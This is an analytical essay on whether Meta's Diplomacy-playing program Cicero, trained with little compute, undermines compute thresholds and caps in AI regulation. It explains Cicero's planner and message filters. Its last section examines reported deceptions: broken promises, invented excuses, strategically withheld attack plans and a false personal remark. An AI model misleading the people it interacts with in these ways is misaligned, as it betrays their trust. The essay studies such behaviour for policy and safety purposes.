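# Whether small strategic AI systems undercut limits on training compute

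## The argument from Cicero, and the terms it uses

Cicero is an AI program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. In 2022 it joined an online league, negotiated with human players in English, and finished near the top. Training it took very little computation compared with the large AI models that worry lawmakers. Soon afterwards, governments and campaigners began to write rules that single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Some people doubt such rules because of Cicero. They argue that if a small program can plot and bargain with people, a limit on size will not stop dangerous AI. This objection combines several claims that need different evidence.

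### Diplomacy and Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players, as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, fight over a map of Europe with 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each spring and autumn turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who can discuss anything. Then all players simultaneously submit an order for each of their armies and fleets to stay put, move, ferry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Equal forces block each other, so a player without allies rarely gets far. For example, a French army can't take Belgium from a German army by itself, but it can if an English fleet in the North Sea supports the attack. Promises aren't binding, so England can promise that support and then order the fleet elsewhere, and France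 finds out only when all the orders are revealed. Outright wins are rare. Cicero's league stopped each game at the end of the game-year 1908 and gave points in proportion to the square of each player's supply centres, so ten centres earned four times as much as five.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* in December 2022. Cicero combines a language model that writes messages to the other players with a planner that predicts what they will do and picks Cicero's moves. It played 40 games against 82 people, whom Meta did not tell that a machine was playing, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Earlier game-playing AI had succeeded at chess, Go and poker, where talking to the opponent has no value. Talking is a large part of Diplomacy, which is why people cite Cicero rather than chess programs in arguments about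 manipulation.

### Training compute

Training a modern AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until the model does well on its examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

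The number 10^20 is a 1 with 20 zeros after it, and raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a thousand A100 chips about a year at full speed, while a run of 10^22 FLOP would take them about nine hours. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP at 2024 prices, and ten times that for 10^26 FLOP.

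Developers often leave total training compute out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, describes two main methods. One multiplies the number of chips by the training time and the chips' top speed, then scales the result down, since chips in large runs usually reach only 30 to 50% of that speed. An image model that trained for 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion operations a second, with 30% utilisation, comes out at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The other method counts the arithmetic from the design of the model. Running an example through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter for each training example (for a language model, each word or piece of a word), multiplied by the number of passes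 over the data. Epoch AI considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of three, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of about thirty. Errors of that size matter much less for a model a thousand times below a legal threshold than for one close to it.

Definitions of training compute differ. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run, because later tuning usually adds only around 1% and developers repeat it many times. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act counts all computation used to improve a model before its release. The choice makes little difference for most language models, but Cicero is less typical. It has a pretrained language model, further training on records of human games, and a planner that learned partly by self-play, or playing against copies of itself. Leaving out any of these would understate its training compute.

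### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. A compute cap is an amount above which nobody may train. Much of the literature uses "threshold" for both, which causes much confusion. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the first kind regulated and the second strict.

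Some proposals combine a ban with a lower threshold for regulation. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keep the ban at 10^24 and call for approval and monitoring from 10^22. The AI Act has only a threshold for regulation, at 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, also had only a threshold, at 10^26.

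The usual case for a compute threshold treats it as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler describe it. Regulators can calculate training compute easily, before the model exists, and use it to choose which models to examine more closely. The results of that examination should then determine what the developer has to do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) conclude in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute should therefore not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and they think this is too indirect for a yes-or-no decision. This argument against compute caps does not depend on Cicero.

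The clearest argument for a cap on training compute comes from people who want AI to remain a tool. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants developers to build AI that people can direct and control, and to avoid systems that are at once highly autonomous, very general and more intelligent than people. Nobody can measure those qualities in a model that does not exist yet, but compute can be counted. Large amounts of it require specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make, and a warehouse of these chips is much harder to move across borders than software. Aguirre compares large-scale compute to enriched uranium, and argues that an agreement between rival powers needs hard, unambiguous limits of this kind if each side is to check on the other.

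A cap also doesn't affect most tools, because narrow systems seldom need much compute. Aguirre's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he says used a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. He proposes a cap at 10^27 FLOP and a duty to report from 10^25 FLOP. He admits that a cap is a blunt instrument and that, unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society, so he also relies on liability and licensing. Scher and colleagues' plan explicitly exempts application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. Both schemes deliberately allow small, specialised systems on the assumption that they are safe. Cicero challenges that assumption because it is small and specialised but doesn't look especially safe.

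### Narrow systems, strategic behaviour and general agency

A system is narrow if it can act competently in only one domain, such as one game, however strong it is there. It may still surprise people within that domain. Aguirre's example is a top chess program, whose moves no human can predict but which will never do anything except play chess.

Strategic behaviour means choosing actions based on how others will probably respond. Chess programs do this, so strategic behaviour does not by itself stop a system from being narrow. Diplomacy requires a richer kind. Bakhtin and colleagues stress that a player has to reason about the other players' beliefs, goals and intentions, including whether they will believe what the player tells them. Much of the alarm about Cicero probably comes from too readily assuming that a system that reasons about people also acts in the world like a person.

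General agency is the ability to pursue goals over long stretches of time and across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. It is close to what Miotti's draft treaty bans outright, whatever its compute, under the name of artificial general intelligence: human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, without confinement to one domain. There is no agreed test for it. Five marks cover most of what people who fear it have in mind:

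- Many domains. The system does competent work on tasks that have little in common, and nobody has to retrain it for each one.
- Long plans. It holds to a goal over days or months and repairs the plan when a step fails.
- Coping with the unfamiliar. It manages in situations unlike those in its training, and picks up new skills as it goes.
- Knowledge of its own situation. It can use facts about itself, for instance that it is a program, that certain people run it, and that they could alter it or switch it off.
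- Gaining resources or influence. It acquires money, computing power, access or allies and puts them to further use. Supply centres on a Diplomacy board don't count, since they are worth nothing once the game is over.

Each mark comes in degrees, and a system can have some without the others. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but forgets each conversation scores well on the first and badly on the second. The proposals for caps are driven by worry about systems with all five. Scher and colleagues describe AI that stops being a passive tool and becomes able to disempower humanity permanently. It is hard to see how a system could do that if it knew nothing of its own situation or could not operate outside one domain.

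### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms the argument from Cicero runs as follows.

1. Cicero plans, bargains and misleads people at strong human level.
2. It needed far less training compute than any legal threshold.
3. Such behaviour (a) is harmful even when it stays within one domain, or (b) carries over into general agency, or (c) shows that general agency will soon be just as cheap.
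4. So compute limits miss what their supporters want them to stop.

The doubtful word in premise 1 is "misleads". Bakhtin and colleagues say they steered Cicero's messages to be largely honest. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a later survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues, which reported several deceptions in Cicero's games that Meta's article had not flagged. One can accept that Cicero plans and bargains while leaving open whether it misleads, but the argument then loses much of its force.

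Premise 2 holds only because it is carefully worded. The stronger claim that no limit would have applied to Cicero is probably false. Cicero falls well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in European law and the caps at 10^24 FLOP. But the lower tiers of the two draft treaties start at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and on a reasonable estimate Cicero is above both, so its developers would have needed to show safeguards or get approval.

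Premise 3 contains three different arguments, which causes most of the confusion. Version 3a doesn't depend on any claim about general AI. It could apply to a program that can only persuade people to hand over their savings, but does so in a hundred thousand conversations at once. Bakhtin and colleagues mention fraud as a conceivable use of language models that pursue a goal in conversation. 3a fails if such skill does little damage outside a game. Even if 3a is true, the step to premise 4 is weak, because a supporter of compute limits can reply that they were never meant to prevent fraud. Heim and Koessler grant that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and look to other regulation to deal with some of them. 3a most directly supports adding another rule alongside compute limits.

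Version 3b is a claim about transfer, meaning performance in one domain that comes from training in another. Defending it requires showing that a system with Cicero's sort of training acquires at least some of the five marks. Aguirre, who does not oppose caps, offers slight support for it when he warns that pushing a system very hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two. If 3b holds, it does the most damage of the three, because a system could stay under the cap and still be what the cap exists to prevent. But 3b can be false while 3a is true, since a system that is superb at swindling people may be helpless at everything else.

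In version 3c, Cicero's low training compute is only a hint of where general models are heading, and Cicero itself may never do anything but play Diplomacy. The relevant evidence is about algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take 10^22 in a little over six years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this trend as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules, and quotes the critic Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

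Supporters of caps have anticipated this. Miotti's draft provides for a review of the limits at least once a year, with the expectation that they will fall, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. But a very low cap may be hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that inspectors could still mostly detect an unconcealed site with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The trend would be the same if Meta had never built Cicero, and one system that needed little compute to play one game is weak evidence of how much compute general agency would need.

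In debate, people who can't defend one version of the argument tend to switch to another. Someone who can't show that Cicero's skill transfers will say that general models trained with little compute are coming anyway, but that claim needs different evidence. The versions also call for different remedies. If 3a is right, lawmakers need rules about what narrow systems may do to people. If 3b is right, they need to supervise training by type as well as by size, and if 3c is right, they need limits that tighten over time.

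The meaning of "miss" in premise 4 also depends on the kind of limit. A threshold used as a filter can miss an occasional risky model and still be worth having, provided other rules catch some of the models it misses. A cap leaves much less room for misses, because it would fail at its main purpose if even one system with general agency could be trained below it, however many larger ones it had stopped.

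## How Cicero plays and where its strength lies

According to Premise 1, Cicero plans and bargains at a strong human level. Meta trained the planner and the language model separately and joined them with a good deal of extra software, which raises the questions of how much each part contributes and how much of the whole system would be useful outside Diplomacy.

### One turn, step by step

Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that helps neither of them. Cicero has just suggested ending the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. England replies, and Cicero has to decide what to do and say next.

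Cicero begins by predicting what each player will do. A neural network that Meta trained on records of human games takes in the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, and assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might submit. This is the anchor policy, a model of how people usually play in such a position after such a conversation. The number of possible orders is enormous, so Cicero keeps only 35 sets for each player. Some of these candidates come from another network, which learned by self-play and ignores messages (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). This second network finds good moves that people seldom make.

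The planner then adjusts the predictions for self-interest, since a player who has promised to withdraw may do better by staying. It takes the other six players one at a time, because conversations are private and what England has told France should not affect the prediction for Germany. For each player it runs 256 rounds. In each round it tries out orders for Cicero and that player, takes the other five players' orders from the self-play network, and scores the resulting position. The score comes from a value function, a network that estimates each player's share of the final points from the board. The planner looks only one turn ahead and relies on the value function to estimate how the rest of the game will go. Cicero then combines the six predictions and picks the orders that do best against them.

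Other players' messages can change Cicero's plan, but it isn't easily talked into a bad move. In the French example, if England agrees, Cicero puts the chance that the English fleet leaves the Channel at 85%, pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90% and strikes at Edinburgh. If a craftier England agrees on condition that France also empties Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would expose it too much.

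Cicero bases every message on an intent, which consists of planned moves for itself and for the player it is writing to. Its own moves are the orders it means to play at that moment. This helps the two players coordinate and makes the message somewhat honest, though it can become false if Cicero later changes its plan. Cicero bargains when it chooses the partner's moves. It lists sets of orders that the partner might realistically play and asks for the one that is best for Cicero. To get on the list, a set must be at least a tenth as probable as the most likely set, both in the planner's prediction and in a model of what people tend to propose.

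The language model writes candidate messages from the intent, and a series of filters rejects many of them. The biggest filter consists of 16 classifiers, networks trained to tell real messages from ones that Meta had deliberately garbled, for instance by changing Paris to Picardy. It rejected 53% of the candidate messages in Cicero's games against people. Another filter, which rejected about 19%, checks whether a message would make Cicero's intended orders look less likely. Simple rules block repetition, insults and subjects such as time zones, on which the model tends to make things up.

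Another filter checks messages for strategic value. In sensitive positions, Cicero drafts eight messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, estimates the effect on its own score and discards the worst three. This is meant to stop it from telling a player where it plans to attack them. When Diplomacy experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they favoured the accepted one 62% of the time. This filter is the only step where Cicero compares wordings by how much they would benefit it, and it only avoids blunders rather than searching for the most persuasive message.

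Cicero replans each time it sends or receives a message. When negotiating time runs out, it submits the last orders it computed.

### How the language model learned to follow intents

Meta started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text, then trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. A model with only this training writes plausible Diplomacy chat, but the chat isn't connected to any plan. To connect the two, Meta needed examples that paired each message with the moves it was about. The game records contain only the messages and the orders that players eventually submitted.

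Those orders make a poor label because the sender may have been lying, or a later message may have changed the plan. So Brown and colleagues trained a separate network to predict orders from conversations, after removing the 5% of turns that seemed most likely to contain a lie. They found these turns by using a dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". To label a message, they cut the conversation off at that point and added a line from each side confirming that the orders were in. The network then predicted what the two players would do if they had just reached agreement. On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, its predictions included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

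The language model then learned to predict each human message from the board, the conversation and the label. During a game, the planner's intent replaces the label. For example, if the plan is for England to land an army in Belgium, the model writes a message asking France for support there, or offering support if the plan is to help France into Belgium.

Two expert players rated messages that the model wrote for 126 situations. They judged that 93% fitted the plan, against 83% for a version that was given the board but no intent and 76% for one that was given only the conversation. They rated 37% of the messages as notably good for an average human player, against 29% and 21% for the other two versions. Both experts were co-authors of the article, but they didn't know which version had written each message.

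Intents also relieve the language model of most of the tactical work, because the planner has already determined which moves are legal and wise. This is probably a large part of why such a small language model was enough.

### The planning rule

The planner's method has the name piKL. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it to get play that is both strong and recognisably human. It treats each player as wanting a high score while also staying close to how people usually play. A number called lambda (λ) sets the balance. Each player chooses probabilities for its actions so as to maximise

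expected value − λ × distance from the anchor policy.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best choice has a simple form:

probability of an action ∝ anchor probability × exp(value / λ).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every action and divides by the total. Take a player with three options, whose values are expected shares of the final score:

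| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Value | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Prediction with λ = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Prediction with λ = 0.01 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

With λ at 0.1, the three products are 0.7 × e¹ = 1.90, 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and 0.1 × e^0.5 = 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 3.55, gives the third row of the table (which adds up to slightly more than one because of rounding). A, the usual choice, is still the most likely, but B's probability has doubled because B is worth more. With λ at 0.01, habit hardly matters, and the prediction is that the player will almost certainly choose B. Each λ of extra value multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by e, or about 2.7. B is worth 0.1 more than A, which is one λ in the first case and ten in the second, so the odds of B over A rise by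 a factor of about 2.7 in the first case and 22,000 in the second.

In a real position, the value of a player's action depends on what the others do, and their choices depend in turn on that player's. The planner therefore works in rounds. In each round, it computes how good each action would be against the others' average behaviour so far, applies the rule, and mixes the result into a running average. Jacob and colleagues proved that this process settles into an equilibrium, a state in which no player could do better on the combined measure of score and habit by changing only its own strategy.

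Cicero expects other players to behave more or less like people but plays much more like a pure optimiser itself, because it uses different values of λ for them and for its own move. When it predicts other players, it draws λ in each round from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 to allow for both people who follow custom and ruthless calculators. (It adjusts these values to the position, and raises them tenfold on the first turn, when people's openings vary a lot.) For its own move, it uses a λ of 0.003 and picks the action with the highest value plus λ times the logarithm of the anchor probability. In the toy case, the habit of choosing A over B would give A an advantage of less than 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points of the final score, while B is better by 10 points.

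The anchor and the values each make up for a weakness in the other. Programs that only imitate people tend to play worse than the people they imitate, in chess and Go as well as Diplomacy, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Meta's paper on an earlier agent that played without talking. They are also easily misled by messages. In one position examined by Brown and colleagues, the imitation network gave a 94% probability that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to go to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the network raised the probability of Belgium to 85%. In the records of human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the network had mistaken a sign of agreement for a cause of it. The planner corrects this by also checking whether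 going to Belgium would be good for England.

Agents trained purely by self-play can do badly with people because they don't learn human customs. Meta's earlier self-play agent, DORA, was superhuman in two-player games but played badly among several people. Even a weak pull towards human play helps. Jacob and colleagues tested this on Diplomacy without talk, using λ for the strength of the pull. Planning with a λ of 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a λ of 0.001, it beat planning without the pull by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human orders.

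Cicero still needed self-play for its value function, because the human records contain only about 100,000 final results, too few to estimate precisely how good a position is. Meta therefore generated more games by self-play, with a fixed anchor policy to keep the program near human customs. The anchor in this stage covered the orders of all seven players jointly, so it contained traces of private deals in human games, such as a support order that fits an ally's move. The copies of Cicero did not exchange messages during self-play, because simulating their conversations would have taken too much compute. Cicero learned to talk by imitation, and its training never rewarded it for a message that helped it win.

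### The trial against people

Meta's evidence that Cicero can beat people comes from one trial. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a "blitz" league, in which each round of negotiation lasts five minutes and a game takes less than two hours. According to Meta AI, the company's research division, Cicero sent an average of 130 messages a game. Its mean score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Because the scores in a game add up to 100%, Cicero's score determines the average of its six opponents. A better comparison is therefore with an equal share, 14.3%, and Cicero's mean score was 1.8 times that.

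Cicero's place in the ranking is less certain. Of the 82 opponents, 37 played only one game. Brown and colleagues' list of scores excludes them, leaving 46 names including Cicero, which is fourth, hence the "top 10%". Of the three players above it, one had played two games and another four. Among the 19 players, including Cicero, who played five or more games, Cicero came second, behind someone who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league, though only six of the 21 entrants played at least five games.

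No opponent met Cicero more than 11 times, and the site hid usernames during play, so people had little chance to learn its habits or hold a past betrayal against it. In Meta's earlier experiments, where players couldn't talk, some had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Short turns probably helped Cicero too. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure kept players from noticing its occasional nonsense, and they expect it to find longer negotiations harder.

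Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Diplomacy AI*, a blog post from shortly after the announcement, attributes most of Cicero's success to this format. Online players like allies who explain their thinking at length, and a person with five minutes can't do that for six others. People also tend to go quiet towards somebody they are about to attack, which reveals their intentions, while Cicero keeps talking to everyone. Mowshowitz would not expect it to do well at a world championship with full-length turns. He also judged its tactics mediocre and its strategy poor based on one sample game, but later qualified this after one of Cicero's developers pointed out that a related engine had won a tournament played without talk.

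His doubts about the format are reasonable, but the format probably explains less of Cicero's strength than he suggests. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues gave players ten minutes a turn and told them that a program was taking part. Cicero still won 20 of 24 games, though copies of it filled more than half the seats.

### What happens when parts are missing

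The trial can't show which part of Cicero made it play well. To find out, Brown and colleagues ran simulated games in which one program faced six copies of another, 280 for each pairing. The six opponents were either full Ciceros or "imitation agents", which hold conversations but choose their moves by copying people, without planning. An equal share is again 14.3%.

| Lone player | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
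|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero without talk, either sent or taken into account | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Planning clearly matters a lot. One Cicero among imitators gets more than twice its share, while one imitator among Ciceros gets less than a third of its share. The value function from self-play is worth about six percentage points against either kind of opponent. (That the weaker version's 25.8% equals Cicero's score against people is a coincidence.)

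Against imitation agents, Cicero did very badly when it sent no messages, and sending more raised its score to half of all the points. The content of the messages hardly mattered, which suggests that Cicero was not winning by persuasion. It scored 35.8% with its nonsense filters switched off and 35.5% without intents or any filters. Both scores were slightly better than the full program's, even though experts had found the messages worse without intents. Fewer filters let more messages through. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages are usually allies, and the imitation agents had learned this pattern, so they responded to frequent messages as if they came from an ally. Brown and colleagues conclude that such opponents are a poor test of dialogue.

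Ciceros are harder to sway with messages. Against six of them, extra messages added 1.4 points, barely more than the margin of error. Playing without messages lowered the score by about four points, less than the weaker value function did. Wongkamjan and colleagues likewise found that the kind of messages Ciceros exchanged affected results far less than which country each one played.

Both kinds of opponent are programs, and people may respond to messages differently. Brown and colleagues did not test a silent Cicero against people, but they compared the orders Cicero submitted in the league with the ones it would have submitted at the start of each turn, before any talk. They counted how often a support order between Cicero and another player matched a move the supported player made. Talking raised this from 2.1 times a game to 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the human players in the same games.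 Conversation thus improved Cicero's coordination with people by about a quarter on this measure, but Cicero still coordinated less well than the players it was beating. Most of its advantage must therefore have come from choosing better moves.

### What Cicero leaves out

Cicero's planner treats a conversation only as information about the orders that players will submit this turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The value function takes in the board and recent orders but no messages, so a position with a trusting ally can get the same value as the same position with a resentful one. When the planner evaluates breaking an agreement, it ignores the loss of trust in later turns, which would be a major concern for a human player, except as far as the orders reflect it.

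Intents are also limited in what they can express. They can represent "you move here and I support you", but not a decision to ask a question, withhold a fact or explain a motive. When Cicero does these things, it is imitating human messages. It also imitates them when it discusses later turns, because the planner chooses moves only for the current turn and an imitation network supplies the rest. Cicero does not check messages for lies. It predicts what a player will do from what that player has said and what would benefit them, and a broken promise is just a case where the two differ.

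Cicero is much more short-sighted than its results suggest. It replans after every message and searches only one turn ahead, which falls well short of the long-term planning that marks general agency. Its foresight comes from its value function, which compresses the experience of a great many games of Diplomacy on one map.

### Hand-built or scaled up

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2022), in *Communications of the ACM*, see Cicero as evidence against the view that AI advances mainly by making models bigger, and call it "hardly a poster child" for that approach. They base this on how much Meta's experts built by hand: separate modules for different tasks, game theory for planning, a symbolic notation that links sentences to moves, and special datasets, including one to correct the model's habit of miscounting units. They consider the design partly neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural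 networks with explicit symbols and rules.

According to Marcus and Davis, the same features tie Cicero to Diplomacy. Human players could probably adapt to a map of Europe in 1400 or to forces that travel by air. Marcus and Davis guess that Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch, and people would first have to play another 125,000 games for it to learn from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, needs no human games, so moving it to a larger Go board would take little new human work.

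The pseudonymous writer Gwern takes the opposite view in *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a LessWrong discussion thread. He argues that the result fits the scaling hypothesis, the idea that more data, parameters and compute account for most progress. In 2020 he predicted that AI would soon master Diplomacy with talk, while researchers in the field expected it to take about a decade. He points out that Cicero's networks would have ranked among the largest in the world only a few years earlier, and he doubts that the hand-built parts are essential. As evidence he cites a figure of 15.5% for messages removed by the filters, but that covers only the simple rules. The 16 classifiers rejected more than half of all drafts. However, the classifiers are themselves neural networks trained mostly on automatically garbled text, so they don't fit the description of a hand-crafted system very well either.

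Another commenter in the thread, LawrenceC, considered Cicero "not much of an update on AI capabilities". He said Meta had built a complicated specialist and, as far as he could see, had used no new techniques. He thought that people who worried more about Cicero than about the progress of general language models had their priorities wrong. Some replied that the lack of new techniques was itself alarming, because it suggested that general AI might also come from combining existing parts. LawrenceC answered that turning narrow modules into a powerful generalist would take a lot of further work. Cicero is evidence for his view, since all the work of joining its parts produced a system that plays one game.

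Marcus and Davis have the better account of how Cicero works, and it weakens the argument against compute limits. Expert labour and human game records can substitute for training compute. Meta supplied by hand much of what a more general model would have had to learn, so Cicero's low training compute partly reflects how well people already understood Diplomacy. This is another reason not to infer from Cicero how much compute general agency needs. Gwern's account is more worrying in the long run, but it doesn't straightforwardly help the critics of compute limits. If larger general models replace the hand-built parts, Cicero's successors will need more training compute and come closer to the thresholds. Gwern also expects further research to make such systems more efficient, and the critics' case would then depend on that happening quickly enough.

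## Whether Cicero deceives people, and how well

Meta presented Cicero as an honest player of Diplomacy, a game that involves deception. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a forum post from the month after the announcement, quotes Mike Lewis, a member of the team, as saying on Twitter that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", though "sometimes it changes its mind". The team, posting as MetaAI_Official in an online question-and-answer session, also said that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed but "does not intentionally lie".

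Park, Goldstein and colleagues went through transcripts of the same games and called Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023). The two sides disagree partly about what counts as deception and partly about what happened in one game.

### Two definitions

Under Park and colleagues' definition, a system deceives when it systematically gives others false beliefs in a way that serves some end besides telling the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text. The system doesn't need beliefs or goals of its own, only a regular pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. A regulator could apply this broad definition to transcripts.

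Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a stricter definition, which Ward had worked out earlier with other colleagues. One player deceives another about a claim if

- it intentionally causes the other player's decision,
- the other player believes the claim, which is false, and
- it does not believe the claim itself.

They define belief and intention by behaviour. A player believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the claim was false. A player intends an effect if the effect is its reason for acting, so that it would have been content to do something else if the effect had been guaranteed anyway.

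Their example is a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. It either holds its ground or retreats. The attacker sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits it only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is holding if strong and retreating if weak. A weak defender that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and scores 1. If it bluffs by holding its ground, the attacker takes it for strong and leaves it alone, so it scores 2. To test for intention, suppose the attacker would stay away whatever the defender did. The weak defender would then retreat and score 3. It therefore holds its ground only to prevent an attack, so the bluff is deception.

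Neither definition depends on whether a program has a mind. The broad definition requires only that false beliefs keep arising and keep serving the program's goals, while the strict one also requires that the program chose the message for its effect on the listener. That added requirement matters a lot for Cicero, because one part of it chooses the moves and another writes its messages.

### Cases that the design explains

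In one case that Park and colleagues describe, Cicero, playing France, agreed with England to keep troops out of an area between them, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero's design easily explains this. The program replans after every message, gives little weight to its earlier promises, and has nothing that makes it tell England the deal is off.

If Cicero meant to keep the promise when it made it, the promise was not deceptive in the strict sense. Cicero later benefits from England's false belief, but it did not send the promise in order to create that belief. In the broad sense the promise probably was deceptive, because Cicero tends to break promises when doing so helps it, and its partner finds out when the orders appear. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Gwern's argument that honesty is a property of the whole system, and that honest parts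 can together produce deceptive behaviour. For example, Cicero's value function may have learned to favour positions next to a trusting, undefended neighbour. Cicero would then drift into positions where betrayal helps it, even if every message was true when sent.

*We need to talk about Cicero* compares Cicero to someone who agrees to share a flat and then gets a dream job in another town. Most people would forgive the change of plan, but not if the person said nothing about it for weeks. Cicero doesn't disclose a change of plan unless its language model happens to generate a message that mentions it.

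Another example from Park and colleagues shows how easy it is to read too much into Cicero's words. Cicero, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. The language model had no access to the planner's reasons, because Cicero's intents contain only moves, so it was imitating the way people excuse themselves rather than reporting a motive.

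Cicero can mislead people without saying anything false, because it filters its messages for strategic value. Suppose Cicero plans to march from Burgundy into Munich, and one of its eight draft messages to Germany hints at this. The planner predicts that Germany would respond by defending Munich, so the draft ranks among the worst three and Cicero discards it. Cicero sends Germany a harmless message instead, and Germany leaves Munich empty. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to not announcing that you are about to play rock in rock-paper-scissors. They set the filter to intervene about 15% of the time.

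That fits the strict definition better than the broken promise does, though most people would call it discretion. Cicero is planning an attack, while Germany acts as though none were coming and would act differently if it knew. The filter also scores messages by their effect on Germany's orders. If those orders were fixed, all eight drafts would have the same value and the filter would reject none of them. Causation is doubtful, since Germany might have left Munich empty without hearing from Cicero at all. The broad definition is harder to apply here, because keeping a secret usually leaves a false belief in place rather than inducing one.

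*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. This seems mistaken, because Meta deliberately built the filter that hides information, and the filter works by predicting what the recipient will do.

Sahbane and colleagues' experiments help explain why Cicero doesn't deceive more. One of their remedies trains an agent as if its signals could not affect the other player's decision. The agent stops deceiving, but it also can't learn to persuade or coordinate, and it learned nothing in a game where influence was the only way to score. Cicero's language model was trained in roughly this way, since it was never rewarded for what its messages made others do. The filter does take those effects into account a little.

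In the strangest case, Meta's systems failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked Cicero where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have made the player trust it more, and in an appendix they attribute the remark to Cicero's goal of winning. More likely, the language model learned to make such remarks from people on webDiplomacy, who often chat about their lives. Bakhtin and colleagues knew about the problem and blocked roughly 100 words and phrases that tended to appear in made-up personal details, but this remark got through.

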